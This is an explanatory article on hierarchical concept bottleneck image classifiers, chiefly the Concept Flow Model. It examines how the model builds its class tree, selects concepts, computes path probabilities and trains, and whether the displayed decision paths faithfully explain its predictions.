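# How hierarchical concept bottlenecks produce decision paths in image classifiers, and what the paths show

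## Concept bottlenecks, decision trees and the terms used for explanations

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose intermediate values have no names. A concept-based classifier first scores the image for named properties, such as "pointed ears", and then computes the class from those scores. In a hierarchical version, the properties sit at the branching points of a tree of classes, and the designers present the path from the top of the tree to a class as the explanation of the prediction.

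The Concept Flow Model (CFM) is a recent classifier of this kind. Wang and Paschke (2026) illustrate it in *Concept Flow Models* with a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten everyday classes. At the top of the tree, the model uses "facial markings" and "fur texture" to separate animals from vehicles. It then uses "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to narrow the animals to domesticated ones, which Wang and Paschke describe as ruling out frogs, birds and deer. Finally, it uses "sensory whiskers" and "rounded facial whisker pads" to separate the cat from the dog and the horse.

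The printed path does not by itself establish that the photograph shows whiskers and pointed ears, that the model detected them there, or that it answered "cat" because of them, in that order. These are separate claims, and whether they hold depends on where the concept scores come from and how the tree uses them.

### From image to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the basic design its name and modern form. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a function g maps an image x to a list of concept scores, and a second function f maps that list to a prediction, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The concept scores are the bottleneck because f never receives the image and can use only the information about it that passes through them.

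Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays and bird photographs. For the x-rays, the model predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade arthritis severity. For the birds, it predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to choose among 200 species. Compared with an ordinary network, the best bottleneck models had slightly lower error on the x-rays, but on the birds the best one misclassified 19.9% of the photographs against 17.5%. The design also lets a user edit the scores. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and f recomputes the grade.

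Both functions learn from examples with concept and class labels, and they can be trained in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both at once, with a penalty that keeps the scores close to the concept labels. A weaker penalty lets the scores differ more from those labels when that helps predict the class.

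The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow in the training set gets the label "black wings", including any whose wings are out of view. A network can therefore predict these labels by recognising the species and inferring its attributes, without using the pixels that show the wing.

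### Concepts without labels

Concept labels are expensive, so many later models, including the CFM, use CLIP instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Training moves the vectors of a true pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are. It is their dot product after each is scaled to length one, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

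Once images and texts share an embedding space, the text encoder can replace much of the manual annotation. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, obtained a vector for "stripes" by feeding the word to CLIP's text encoder, without any images labelled for stripes. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, automated the choice of concepts too. Their system, LaBo, prompts the language model GPT-3 to describe each class, with questions such as "what does an axolotl look like?", and collects 500 sentences per class. It then cuts the sentences into short phrases, deletes the class names and, by default, keeps 50 distinctive and varied phrases per class. CLIP scores every phrase against the image. A linear layer then multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class.

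The CFM gets its scores in much the same way. Each concept activation is the cosine between the vector of the whole image and the vector of a phrase. Nobody labelled the cat photograph for whiskers, and no step in the CFM's training checks that the activation of "pointed ears" goes up when the ears are pointed, so the model depends entirely on CLIP for that.

### Hard and soft trees

A decision tree consists of nodes joined by branches. The root is the node at the top, an internal node has child nodes below it, and a leaf has none. A decision path is the sequence of nodes from the root to one leaf. In the CFM each leaf stands for one class, so each class has exactly one path. Every photograph classified as a cat therefore has the same path through animal and domesticated animal, and the path alone gives no information about the photograph beyond its predicted class. Only the probabilities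 and concept activations along the path differ between these photographs.

The familiar kind of decision tree is called a hard tree. Each internal node applies an if-then test, as *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) explains. Together, the tests send the input to a single leaf, and the branches not taken do not affect the prediction.

A soft tree gives every branch a probability instead. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built such trees for handwritten digits, among other data. Each internal node computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and a sigmoid function turns the sum into the probability of going right rather than left. Every image reaches every leaf with some probability, which is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to that leaf. A node's weights form a filter that can be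 viewed as a picture. In one tree, a node near the bottom had only 3s and 8s left to distinguish, and its filter responded to the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8.

Frosst and Hinton could have let all the leaves of their soft decision tree contribute to the answer in proportion to their probabilities. This gave marginally better accuracy, but a full explanation would have had to include every filter in the tree. They chose to use only the most probable leaf, whose explanation is the short list of filters on its path. Their best tree reached 96.76% accuracy on the digits, against 99.21% for the neural network that had helped to train it.

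The CFM is a soft tree that uses sets of named concepts in place of pixel filters. For the cat photograph, the model also gives the vehicle branch a probability (presumably a tiny one), and it compares all ten leaves before picking the most probable. "Ruling out" the frog means giving its branch little probability. Animal comes before domesticated animal in the path because it is higher in the tree. The order doesn't show when each node was evaluated, and the computer can evaluate the nodes in parallel.

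### Information leakage

Wang and Paschke designed the tree to limit a fault of flat bottlenecks, which keep all their concepts in a single layer. When they gave the same cat photograph to a flat CLIP-based model, its nine most activated concepts included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". They count this as information leakage, which means that a model uses information in the concept scores beyond what the concepts' names describe.

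The phrase "vehicle body paint" can help a classifier recognise cats because CLIP represents it as a direction in its space, and every image has some cosine with that direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that cat photographs average 0.12 on the phrase and dog photographs 0.14, because their backgrounds differ or for some reason nobody can identify. A linear layer can put a large weight on the phrase and use that gap to tell cats from dogs. With enough phrases, the scores jointly preserve most of what the image vector contains, regardless of what the phrases mean, so even random phrases can support accurate classification.

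The cat example is suggestive but not conclusive, because a high activation does not show how the model weighted it. A model that treated "side doors" as evidence against a cat would be using the phrase as intended. The tree also only partly solves the problem. Wang and Paschke report that the CFM assigns the two phrases to its vehicle concepts. But the root has to distinguish animals from vehicles and draws its candidate concepts from both groups, so a cat's path could still include vehicle phrases.

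Leakage was first found in models with labelled concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the x-ray bottleneck to one concept at a time and compared it with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The jointly trained model had the lower error for all ten concepts (0.44 to 0.50, against 0.59 to 0.80), so its single score probably carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage does not require joint training. They trained a network to score digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network used those two scores to tell odd digits from even ones and was right 69% of the time, where they expected 50%. They argue that a graded score reflects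 how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that these distances carry information about the structure of the data.

Researchers do not fully agree on which models avoid leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish extra information about the class from extra information about other concepts. They hold that a model that learns its concepts separately and rounds each score to yes or no cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Parisini and colleagues define leakage against a baseline of true concept labels, so learned concepts leak when they hold more information about the class than the true ones do. CLIP-based models usually come without such labels, which makes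 their leakage harder to measure directly.

### Readable, grounded, faithful

Papers on these models tend to use "interpretable" for several qualities at once. The easiest to achieve is readability, which means a person can follow the words and the route. The cat's path is very readable, and it would be just as readable next to a different photograph.

Grounding is the match between a concept's activation and the presence of the named property in the image. Yang and colleagues give the example of a concept named "usually round" that ranks circles and stripes equally high, which makes the name misleading. To measure grounding in LaBo, they showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked which images the concept applied to. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. In their bird models, the score for "wing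 pattern" depended on the entire bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks, but labels decided by a vote for each species would encourage this kind of result.

Wang and Paschke acknowledge that the CFM sometimes activates concepts absent from the image. They think this is probably because CLIP matches whole images to whole texts and does not tie phrases to image regions. A cat photographed from behind could well score high on "whisker pads", because both the phrase and the picture are associated with cats.

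Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the computation that produced the prediction, whether or not the explanation sounds plausible. A concept bottleneck makes faithful explanation easier because f uses only the concept scores, so a complete list of scores and weights reproduces the prediction exactly. People usually see only part of that list, though. For example, Wang and Paschke's figure of the cat's path shows the three most activated concepts at each node. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. Koh and colleagues stress that editing a concept changes a value inside the model, not the concept in reality.

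An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a "pointed ears" concept might track pointed ears perfectly while the node gives it a weight near zero and sorts images by "fur texture". A path that displays "pointed ears" because of its high activation is then readable and grounded, but it misdescribes the computation. The flat model's full table of scores and weights for the cat is faithful but not grounded, because every number in it is part of the computation, but the high score for "vehicle body paint" corresponds to nothing in the photograph. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases either, since leaked information improves predictions. A faithful explanation can also be too long for anyone to follow. At LaBo's default of 50 phrases per class, a model for 200 bird species has 10,000 concepts, and a complete account of one prediction would have to list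 them all.

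## How the tree is built and each node is given its concepts

The CFM shortens the list of concepts behind a prediction by dividing the concepts among the nodes of a tree. Wang and Paschke first use clustering to build the tree from the training images, then choose concepts for each node, and then train the weights that route an image. The three steps together take between six minutes and five hours, depending on the dataset. CLIP stays fixed, so its image vectors need to be computed only once.

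### Clustering the classes

Wang and Paschke represent each class as a single vector by running its training images through CLIP's image encoder and averaging the results, so CIFAR-10 gives ten vectors. The vector for cats reflects whatever the cat photographs have in common, which probably includes carpets and sofas as well as fur.

Agglomerative clustering then builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with every class as its own group, merges the two groups that are cheapest to merge, and repeats until one group remains. Wang and Paschke use Ward's method, which defines the cost of a merge as the increase in squared distances between the members of a group and its centre. For groups A and B, with n_A and n_B classes and centres c_A and c_B, the increase is

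n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖c_A − c_B‖²

Merging two single classes at distance d increases the within-cluster sum of squares by d²/2. Merging two groups of four classes at the same distance increases it by 2d², four times as much, so Ward's method tends to merge small groups before large ones.

Ten classes need nine merges. Each merge creates an internal node with two children, and the last one creates the root. The algorithm has no access to class names or concepts. If the averages for birds and airplanes were close because both sets of photographs are full of sky, it would merge the two classes.

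A sensible-looking tree is only weak evidence that CLIP has learned categories such as "animal". *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) tested how well CLIP's vectors follow an existing class hierarchy. The image vectors followed it approximately even in a randomly initialised model, and more closely after pretraining. Some of the structure presumably comes from simple similarities in colour and layout, which an untrained network still preserves.

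### Pruning

The full binary tree has a node for every merge, even between classes that look almost the same, and each node would need its own share of the concepts. Wang and Paschke therefore choose a percentile of the merge distances and remove the internal nodes below it, which leaves fewer nodes with more children each. In the cat example, one node separates cat, dog and horse, although the clustering must have merged two of them first. As an alternative, they suggest fitting a simple linear classifier at each node and removing the nodes where its accuracy is low.

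For their main comparisons, Wang and Paschke set the percentile so that exactly four internal nodes remain, however many classes there are. The last column below follows from the number of branches, which is k + m − 1 for a tree with k leaves and m internal nodes.

| Dataset | Classes | Merges | Pruning percentile | Average children per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 10 | 9 | 60th | 3.25 |
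| CIFAR-100 (common objects) | 100 | 99 | 96th | 25.75 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 101 | 100 | 96th | 26 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 199 | 98th | 50.75 |
| TinyImageNet (small pictures of varied categories) | 200 | 199 | 98th | 50.75 |

The CIFAR-10 tree keeps nearly half of its merges, and its path to "cat" narrows the options gradually. The bird tree keeps 4 of its 199 merges, so a path to a bird species has two or three steps, and at least one node has to choose among dozens of options at once, much as a flat bottleneck does. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, Wang and Paschke use five internal nodes, with an average of about 201 children each. These larger models sort images coarsely and then choose among a very large number of options.

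### Naming the nodes

After the clustering, Wang and Paschke name the nodes from the root down. They give a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) the names of the classes under each node and ask for concise, mutually exclusive group names. The model named the group of cat, dog and horse "Domesticated".

A node's name plays no part in the computation, so renaming "Domesticated" to "Group 7" in a finished model would leave every probability unchanged. Names can have an indirect effect before the concepts are fixed. The prompt that generates concepts includes the names of a class's parent nodes, so different names might lead to different concepts.

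The name given to a group doesn't explain why its classes were clustered together, because the clustering used image vectors and the language model received a list of words. Cats, dogs and horses might be named "domesticated animals", but domestication isn't directly visible in a photograph. Their average image vectors may be similar because people photograph them in similar places, or because all three have fur and four legs. A language model can produce a fluent name for almost any three animals, so the name is little evidence that the grouping is sound.

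In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) also clustered class averages, but used cosine distance and the average distance between groups instead of Ward's method. To name each internal node, they averaged the vectors of its children and chose the term with the closest text vector from WordNet, a large database of English words. In a tree for the CIFAR-10 classes built with SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, bird and deer shared a parent named "avifaunal", which means relating to bird life.

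The WordNet term "avifaunal" describes a deer poorly, but it alerts the reader to an odd group. A language model given "bird" and "deer" would more likely suggest something like "wild animals", which would make the group look natural. However, Schwalbe and colleagues allow each WordNet term to name only one node, so some nodes may get a term that is not their closest match.

Wang and Paschke recommend that a person review the tree, because its shape changes with the version of CLIP and the pruning threshold. They find the trees coherent for everyday objects and actions, and expect manual changes to be needed mainly in specialised fields. Choosing the CLIP version with the most sensible tree should make the paths easier to read. But the tree is then sensible partly because it was selected for that, so it is weaker evidence of how CLIP organises images in general.

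### Proposing concepts

Wang and Paschke use a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to propose concepts one class at a time. They send it batches of training images along with the class name, its parent nodes, its sibling classes (dog and horse for cat, for example) and the concepts already found for it. They ask for short phrases, some describing traits that fit the parent category and others describing traits that distinguish the class from its siblings. They repeat this until the class has enough concepts or the images run out.

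Each internal node takes as candidates all the concepts of the classes below it, so the root starts with every concept for every class. There is no separate request for concepts that distinguish animals from vehicles, so any phrase at the root was originally written for one class, such as the cat or the truck. The instruction to include traits of the parent category makes general phrases more likely but does not guarantee that a phrase fits the whole branch.

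Two filters then shorten the list. The first removes any phrase that contains a class name, because with "looks like a cat" as a concept, the model could use CLIP's own ability to recognize cats. Phrases with closely related words can still remain, such as "bowler's side-on stance" for the class "bowling". The second compares the text vectors of the phrases within each node and, when two have a cosine similarity above 0.9, keeps only the earlier one. This removes close paraphrases but allows considerable overlap. For example, "sensory whiskers" and "rounded facial whisker pads" both remain at the last node of the cat's path.

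Wang and Paschke generated concepts this way for the paths they display. For the accuracy comparisons, they reused LaBo's published concepts so that their model and LaBo would start from the same candidates. They also used a larger version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) for the displayed paths and a smaller one (ViT-B/32) for most of the accuracy figures. The two sets of models therefore differ in their concepts and possibly in their trees, so the accuracy figures do not measure the accuracy of the models that produced the displayed paths.

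### Choosing among the candidates

The next step keeps the phrases whose scores are most useful for classification. Wang and Paschke compute the cosine between each candidate phrase and the training images, and fit a logistic regression to these scores. The regression gives each phrase a weight for each class and turns the weighted sums into class probabilities. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to the error that the fitting minimises. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, so only the more useful phrases keep a weight. The importance of phrase j is the sum of its absolute weights over the classes l:

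I_j = Σ_l |W_lj|

The node keeps the phrases with the highest importance. For very large datasets, a balanced sample of up to 15,000 images is enough for this step. The finished model does not use these regression weights. It learns new ones in training, so the phrase that was most important during selection may not have the largest weight later. Wang and Paschke also tried four other ways of selecting phrases, and all of them gave lower accuracy.

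Because the formula uses absolute values, a phrase that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. The regression doesn't test whether a phrase is true of an image, so phrases that separate the classes through information leakage can also rank high. The node for cats, dogs and horses gets no vehicle phrases such as "side doors" because its candidate list contains only phrases written for those three classes.

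The root doesn't have this protection, so the regression's target matters there. The equation in the main text of Wang and Paschke's paper predicts all the classes in the dataset, while the appendix describes predicting which child of the node an image belongs to. At the root of the CIFAR-10 tree, the equation would reward a phrase that separates cats from dogs, even though the root doesn't have to distinguish them. The appendix version would reward only phrases that separate the root's own branches, which makes more sense for a routing node.

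### How many concepts each node gets

The number of concepts r for a node with c children is

r = max(α · c + (1 − α) · B, r_min)

B is the equal share, the total number of concepts N divided by the number of internal nodes m. The setting α ranges from 0, where every node gets the equal share, to 1, where every node gets one concept per child. The minimum r_min is 1 in all the experiments.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke set a total of 60 concepts and an α of 0.6. With four internal nodes, B is 60 / 4 = 15. A node with three children, like the one for cat, dog and horse, then gets

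0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15 = 1.8 + 6 = 7.8

or about eight concepts. A node with two children gets 7.2 and one with four gets 8.4, so the number of children makes little difference here. It matters more for the birds, where N is 400 and α is 0.8. A node with 51 species below it gets 0.8 × 51 + 0.2 × 100 = 60.8 concepts, and one with only two children gets 21.6.

These numbers don't add up to the stated totals. A tree with ten classes and four internal nodes has 13 branches, so the formula assigns 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 60 = 31.8 concepts across the whole CIFAR-10 tree, about half of the 60. Wang and Paschke state that all the models they compare have the same total, and refer readers to their code for further details on the allocation. Either the code distributes the remaining concepts another way, or the CFM had fewer concepts than the flat models.

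### Trees from WordNet and from trained weights

Some networks use a class hierarchy without sending images through it. In their survey of combinations of neural networks and decision trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) distinguish these networks from neural decision trees, which contain both the hierarchy and the branching decisions. The CFM is a neural decision tree, so its hierarchy determines which distinctions its nodes have to make.

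WordNet is a common source of hierarchies. It arranges nouns by the relation "is a kind of", so a cat is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Its groups already have accurate names. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) object in *NBDT* that WordNet follows meaning rather than appearance. It places birds closer to cats than to planes because birds and cats are both animals, but they argue that birds look more like planes in photographs because both are in the sky.

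Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, tested this relationship on the CIFAR-100 classes by comparing five similarity measures based on WordNet with five based on images, ranging from pixel differences to the mistakes of trained networks. Classes that are close in WordNet tended to look more alike, beyond the trivial fact that a class resembles itself. There were clear exceptions, such as orchids and sunflowers, which are both flowers but look quite different. WordNet is thus an imperfect guide to appearance, though a better one than the bird and plane example suggests.

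Their results also show that visual similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. The five visual measures had an average rank correlation with each other of only 0.17 (1 would mean the same ordering of class pairs). The five WordNet measures averaged 0.89, partly because they all use the same hierarchy. A tree built from CLIP vectors therefore reflects similarity as CLIP measures it rather than appearance in general.

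Cutting the WordNet tree at a fixed depth can also produce groups of very uneven size, as *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026) found when grouping the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a routing tree, a very large group means that one node has to separate most of the classes. Clustering CLIP's text vectors for the phrase "a photo of [class name]" gave groups of more balanced size.

A language model can write the hierarchy directly. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Anchoring for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) gives a model the list of class names and asks for a tree in which each class appears exactly once and every parent is a true category for its children. As with WordNet, the names determine the groups, whereas the CFM forms the groups first and then has to find names that fit them. Paths through the language model's tree should make sense in words, but the groups may be hard to separate in images.

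Wan and colleagues build their Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT) from the last layer of an ordinary trained classifier, which has one list of weights per class. They scale each list to length one and cluster the results into a binary tree. Each internal node gets the average of the weights of the classes below it, and the model uses these averages to route images. Classes end up together when the classifier uses similar features to recognise them. The CFM builds its tree from CLIP's image vectors alone, without a trained classifier.

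NBDT nodes also get their names afterwards, from the closest WordNet category that covers all the classes below. Wan and colleagues note that WordNet has no suitable category for some visual groups, such as fish and boats, which may belong together because both appear in water, or pencils and wires, because both are cylindrical. So they tested whether a name fitted. They took a node labelled as separating animals from vehicles and gave it images of both from classes the network had never been trained on, and it sent 80 to 95% of them to the expected side. A similar test would work for a CFM node, and would give better evidence for its name than a review of its class list.

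The quality of a weight-based tree depends on the network. A tree built from a network with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 separated all the animals from all the vehicles, while one built from a network with 93.64% accuracy grouped the frog, the cat and the airplane together. Wan and colleagues think more accurate networks arrange their weights in a more visually sensible way. A tree with strange groupings can therefore still correctly describe the network it came from.

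Wang and Paschke found that the CFM was more accurate with a tree built from CLIP's image vectors than with a weight-based or random tree on four of five datasets. CLIP's text vectors might have given more familiar groups. Across 13 models and four datasets, Schwalbe and colleagues found that text encoders produced trees closer to human taxonomies, while image encoders were better at telling classes apart.

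### Classes that do not nest

Wang and Paschke's method fixes the tree before training, although their literature review describes it as learned "end-to-end". Training changes the weights inside the nodes but cannot move a class to another branch. They list the fixed tree as a limitation because it relies on the classes forming a hierarchy. Some tasks have no clear hierarchy, and others have overlapping categories.

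Clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, so getting a tree doesn't show that that assumption holds. Wang and Paschke made their random trees by running the same algorithm on random numbers.

Even the ten classes of CIFAR-10 don't fit neatly into a hierarchy. A horse is domesticated, like a cat or a dog, but it has hooves and long legs, like a deer. The tree in the cat example groups the horse with the cat and the dog, so the node above has to separate the deer from all three. "Hooves" would be an awkward concept for that node because it fits both the deer and the horse.

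## How path probabilities are computed and a class is chosen

In Wang and Paschke's CFM, a small classifier at every internal node of the tree assigns the node's children probabilities that sum to 1. To classify an image, the model multiplies these probabilities along each path, adjusts each product by a class-specific factor, and picks the class with the highest result.

### The calculation at one node

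Take a node v with r concepts and c children. Let z be CLIP's vector for the image and t_j its vector for concept j, both scaled to length one. The activation of the concept is the cosine between them:

a_j = z · t_j

The node has a learned weight W_jk for every pair of a concept j and a child k. The score of child k is the weighted sum of the activations:

s_k = a_1 · W_1k + a_2 · W_2k + … + a_r · W_rk

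A softmax function turns the scores into transition probabilities:

p(v → k) = exp(s_k / T_v) / Σ_i exp(s_i / T_v)

The sum in the denominator runs over all c children. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. T_v is the node's temperature, a positive number learned separately for each node. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. If two children score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.5.

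Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every weight at the node, so a node can't do anything with the temperature that it couldn't do with the weights alone. The temperature can only change how training proceeds. That seems to matter in practice, since accuracy fell when Wang and Paschke removed the temperature.

### The product along a path

The path probability of a class l is the product of the transition probabilities from the root to its leaf:

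P(l) = p(root → v_1) × p(v_1 → v_2) × … × p(v_n → l)

Multiplying the probabilities along a path makes sense because each one is a conditional probability. The root estimates how likely the image is to show an animal, and the next node estimates how likely it is to show a domesticated animal if it shows an animal. The product would be correct if every transition probability were correct, even if the decisions were not independent.

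Wang and Paschke print the transition probabilities for four images. For a TinyImageNet picture that the model misclassified, they are 100%, 69.24% and 99.21%. Their product is 1 × 0.6924 × 0.9921 = 0.6869, which matches the printed path probability of 68.69%. The other three printed path probabilities also match the products of their transition probabilities.

The model doesn't rank the classes by P(l) itself. It first multiplies each path probability by a learned positive number b_l, one for each class, which Wang and Paschke describe as calibrating the confidence of the path:

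score(l) = b_l × P(l)

The model predicts the class with the highest score. All four printed path probabilities are plain products that leave out the class factor b, so the percentage shown next to a path determines the prediction only if the class factors are equal.

### The greedy path and the best leaf

A person who reads a tree from the top naturally takes the more probable branch at each node. The result is the greedy path, and it can end at a different class from the one the CFM chooses. Suppose, with invented figures and equal class factors, that a tree with four classes produces these probabilities for an image:

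| Class | First step | Second step | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dog | animal, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Car | vehicle, 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Truck | vehicle, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Animal has the higher probability at the root, so the greedy path ends at the cat or the dog. The CFM outputs "car" because 0.38 is the highest value in the last column. If the probabilities are accurate, car is the most likely single class, even though the image is more likely to show an animal than a vehicle. Someone who minds confusing animals with vehicles more than confusing cats with dogs might still prefer the greedy prediction.

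The path probability of a class depends only on the nodes along its own path, but whether the class wins also depends on the other branches. If the vehicle node had split evenly between car and truck, each would have had a path probability of 0.20, and the model would have chosen one of the animals even though nothing on the path to cat or dog had changed. Similarly, if the animal node had given cat 0.70, cat would have reached 0.42 and beaten car.

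Wang and Paschke describe the concepts outside a decision path as structurally isolated from the prediction. These concepts do not affect the path's probability, but they can affect which class is chosen. In the example, a phrase such as "side doors" at the vehicle node can change whether the model predicts "cat" by making "car" more or less probable.

The greedy path and the best leaf can disagree only when the best leaf has a path probability of 0.5 or less. The path probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1, so if one leaf has more than 0.5, the others have less than 0.5 combined, and none of them can win when the class factors are equal. The greedy path must also lead to that leaf, because a product above 0.5 requires every factor to be above 0.5.

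The printed transitions sometimes give a tighter limit. For the misclassified picture, the losing branch at the second node had a probability of 30.76%, so no leaf below it can have a higher path probability. The winning branch had 68.69%, so a class in the losing branch would need a class factor at least 2.2 times the winning class's to overturn the result. For a photograph of bowling with a path probability of 99.90%, the ratio would have to be about 1,000, so in such cases the path alone practically determines the prediction.

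### How much a concept contributes to a branch

The equations show why the most activated concepts, which Wang and Paschke display at each node, need not be the most influential. For two children A and B of the same node, dividing one probability by the other cancels the softmax denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves a sum with one term for each concept:

ln [p(A) / p(B)] = Σ_j a_j × (W_jA − W_jB) / T_v

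Concept j's contribution to A over B is its activation times the difference between its weights for A and B, divided by the temperature. Adding 10 to both weights would leave every probability unchanged, because only their difference matters.

Here is an invented example for a node that separates cats from dogs at a temperature of 0.5:

| Concept | Activation | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Contribution to cat over dog |
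|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fur | 0.30 | 6.0 | 5.8 | +0.12 |
| Sensory whiskers | 0.25 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −1.00 |
| Rounded facial whisker pads | 0.20 | 7.0 | 2.0 | +2.00 |

The contributions add up to 1.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.75 for the cat. "Soft fur" has the highest activation but contributes little to the sum. "Sensory whiskers" has the second highest but counts against the cat. This can easily happen when two phrases have similar meanings, as these whisker phrases do. Their activations tend to rise and fall together, so training can give one a large positive weight and partly offset it with a negative weight on the other.

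Even the contribution can be misleading, because it is measured from an activation of zero. CLIP's cosines between photographs and phrases are usually positive and vary little from one image to the next. If "rounded facial whisker pads" has an average activation of 0.19 over all the cat and dog photographs, then 1.90 of its 2.00 contribution is present in a typical photograph of either animal, and only 0.10 is due to this one. Many classifiers put a baseline preference for a class into a separate constant, but the CFM's node equation has none, so the preference has to come from the activations. To explain why one photograph was classified as a cat, it would make more sense to multiply the weight difference by the activation minus its average.

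When a node has more than two children, a concept's contribution also depends on which two children are compared. A phrase about whiskers may separate the cat from the horse very well but not help separate it from the dog. If a node has fifty bird species below it, the winning species can be compared with 49 others, and each concept's contribution can differ in every comparison.

For the uncertain node with probabilities of 69.24% and 30.76%, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.81, so the contributions of all its concepts must add up to 0.81. The published table doesn't show which concepts account for this total. It gives one number for each of the three most activated concepts, and these numbers are labeled as weights in the heading but as concept activations in the table's title. Either way, calculating a contribution requires the activation, both weights and the temperature.

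### The class factor and the training loss

Training adjusts the weights, temperatures and class factors to minimise the average negative logarithm of the true class's score:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln [b_y × P(y)]

The sum runs over the n training images, and y is the true class of each. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss for one image is −ln b_y plus a separate term for each node on the path to y. The nodes share no weights, and CLIP stays fixed, so minimizing the loss as printed gives the same solution as fitting a separate logistic regression at each node, using only images of the classes below it. For example, photographs of cats don't affect the vehicle node's weights.

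Path probabilities add up to 1 across the leaves, but the class factors can make the scores add up to more or less than 1. In the four-class example, a factor of 1.3 for the cat and 1 for the other classes would give the cat a score of 0.39, higher than the car's, and bring the total to 1.09. A more serious problem is that nothing in the loss as printed stops the factors from growing. Doubling all of them lowers the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, without changing any prediction, and this can be repeated indefinitely, so the loss has no minimum.

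Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would solve this. A common increase in b would then cancel out, and raising the factor for one class would lower the probabilities of the others. The published description does not make clear whether the model does this. Wang and Paschke's analysis of computing time says that training evaluates only the path to the true class, which rules out dividing by a sum over all leaves. However, accuracy fell when they removed the class factors. It would be surprising for the factors to help much under the printed loss, because they have no influence on the other weights and each one only grows at a rate that depends on how often its class occurs.

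Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. When they added a separate loss for the choice at each node on the true path, accuracy fell slightly. The printed loss already consists of those terms, apart from b, so adding them again should only count them twice. Neither result is decisive, because small differences could be noise, and a loss that keeps falling would also delay the rule that stops training when progress stalls. Their supplementary code should settle the question.

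### Path probability and the chance of being right

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% probability are correct. Wang and Paschke report no calibration test for the CFM. Their softmax guarantees only that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up correctly, which does not make them calibrated.

Small errors at the nodes also compound. Suppose each of three nodes assigns a probability of 0.99 to the child it selects, but selects the correct child for only 95% of the images that reach it. The path probability is then 0.97, but the model classifies only about 86% of images correctly.

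The tree has no branch for "none of these". Wan and colleagues tested their NBDT for CIFAR-10 on images of things it had not been trained to recognise. It classified 88% of seashore photographs as vehicles with a blue background, mostly ships, and 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often dogs. A softmax divides all the probability among a node's children, so a high path probability at best supports one class over the others in the tree.

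### Soft decision trees

The product of branch probabilities is much older than the CFM. In the soft decision trees of Frosst and Hinton, the probability of going right at a node is

σ(β × (x · w + b))

where x is the image's pixels, w the node's filter, b a constant and σ the sigmoid function. The multiplier β does the work of 1/T_v in the CFM, and Frosst and Hinton introduced it to avoid very indecisive branches.

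Unlike the CFM's leaves, each leaf in Frosst and Hinton's tree holds a learned probability distribution over all the classes, so several leaves can favour the same digit, and no label determines in advance which branch an image should take. Training could therefore get stuck with a node that sent nearly every image to the same side, because the sigmoid is almost flat there and provides hardly any gradient. They added a penalty for unequal use of the two branches and halved it at each level down the tree, since an uneven split may be appropriate at a lower node. The CFM avoids this problem because its fixed tree determines the correct branch for every training image.

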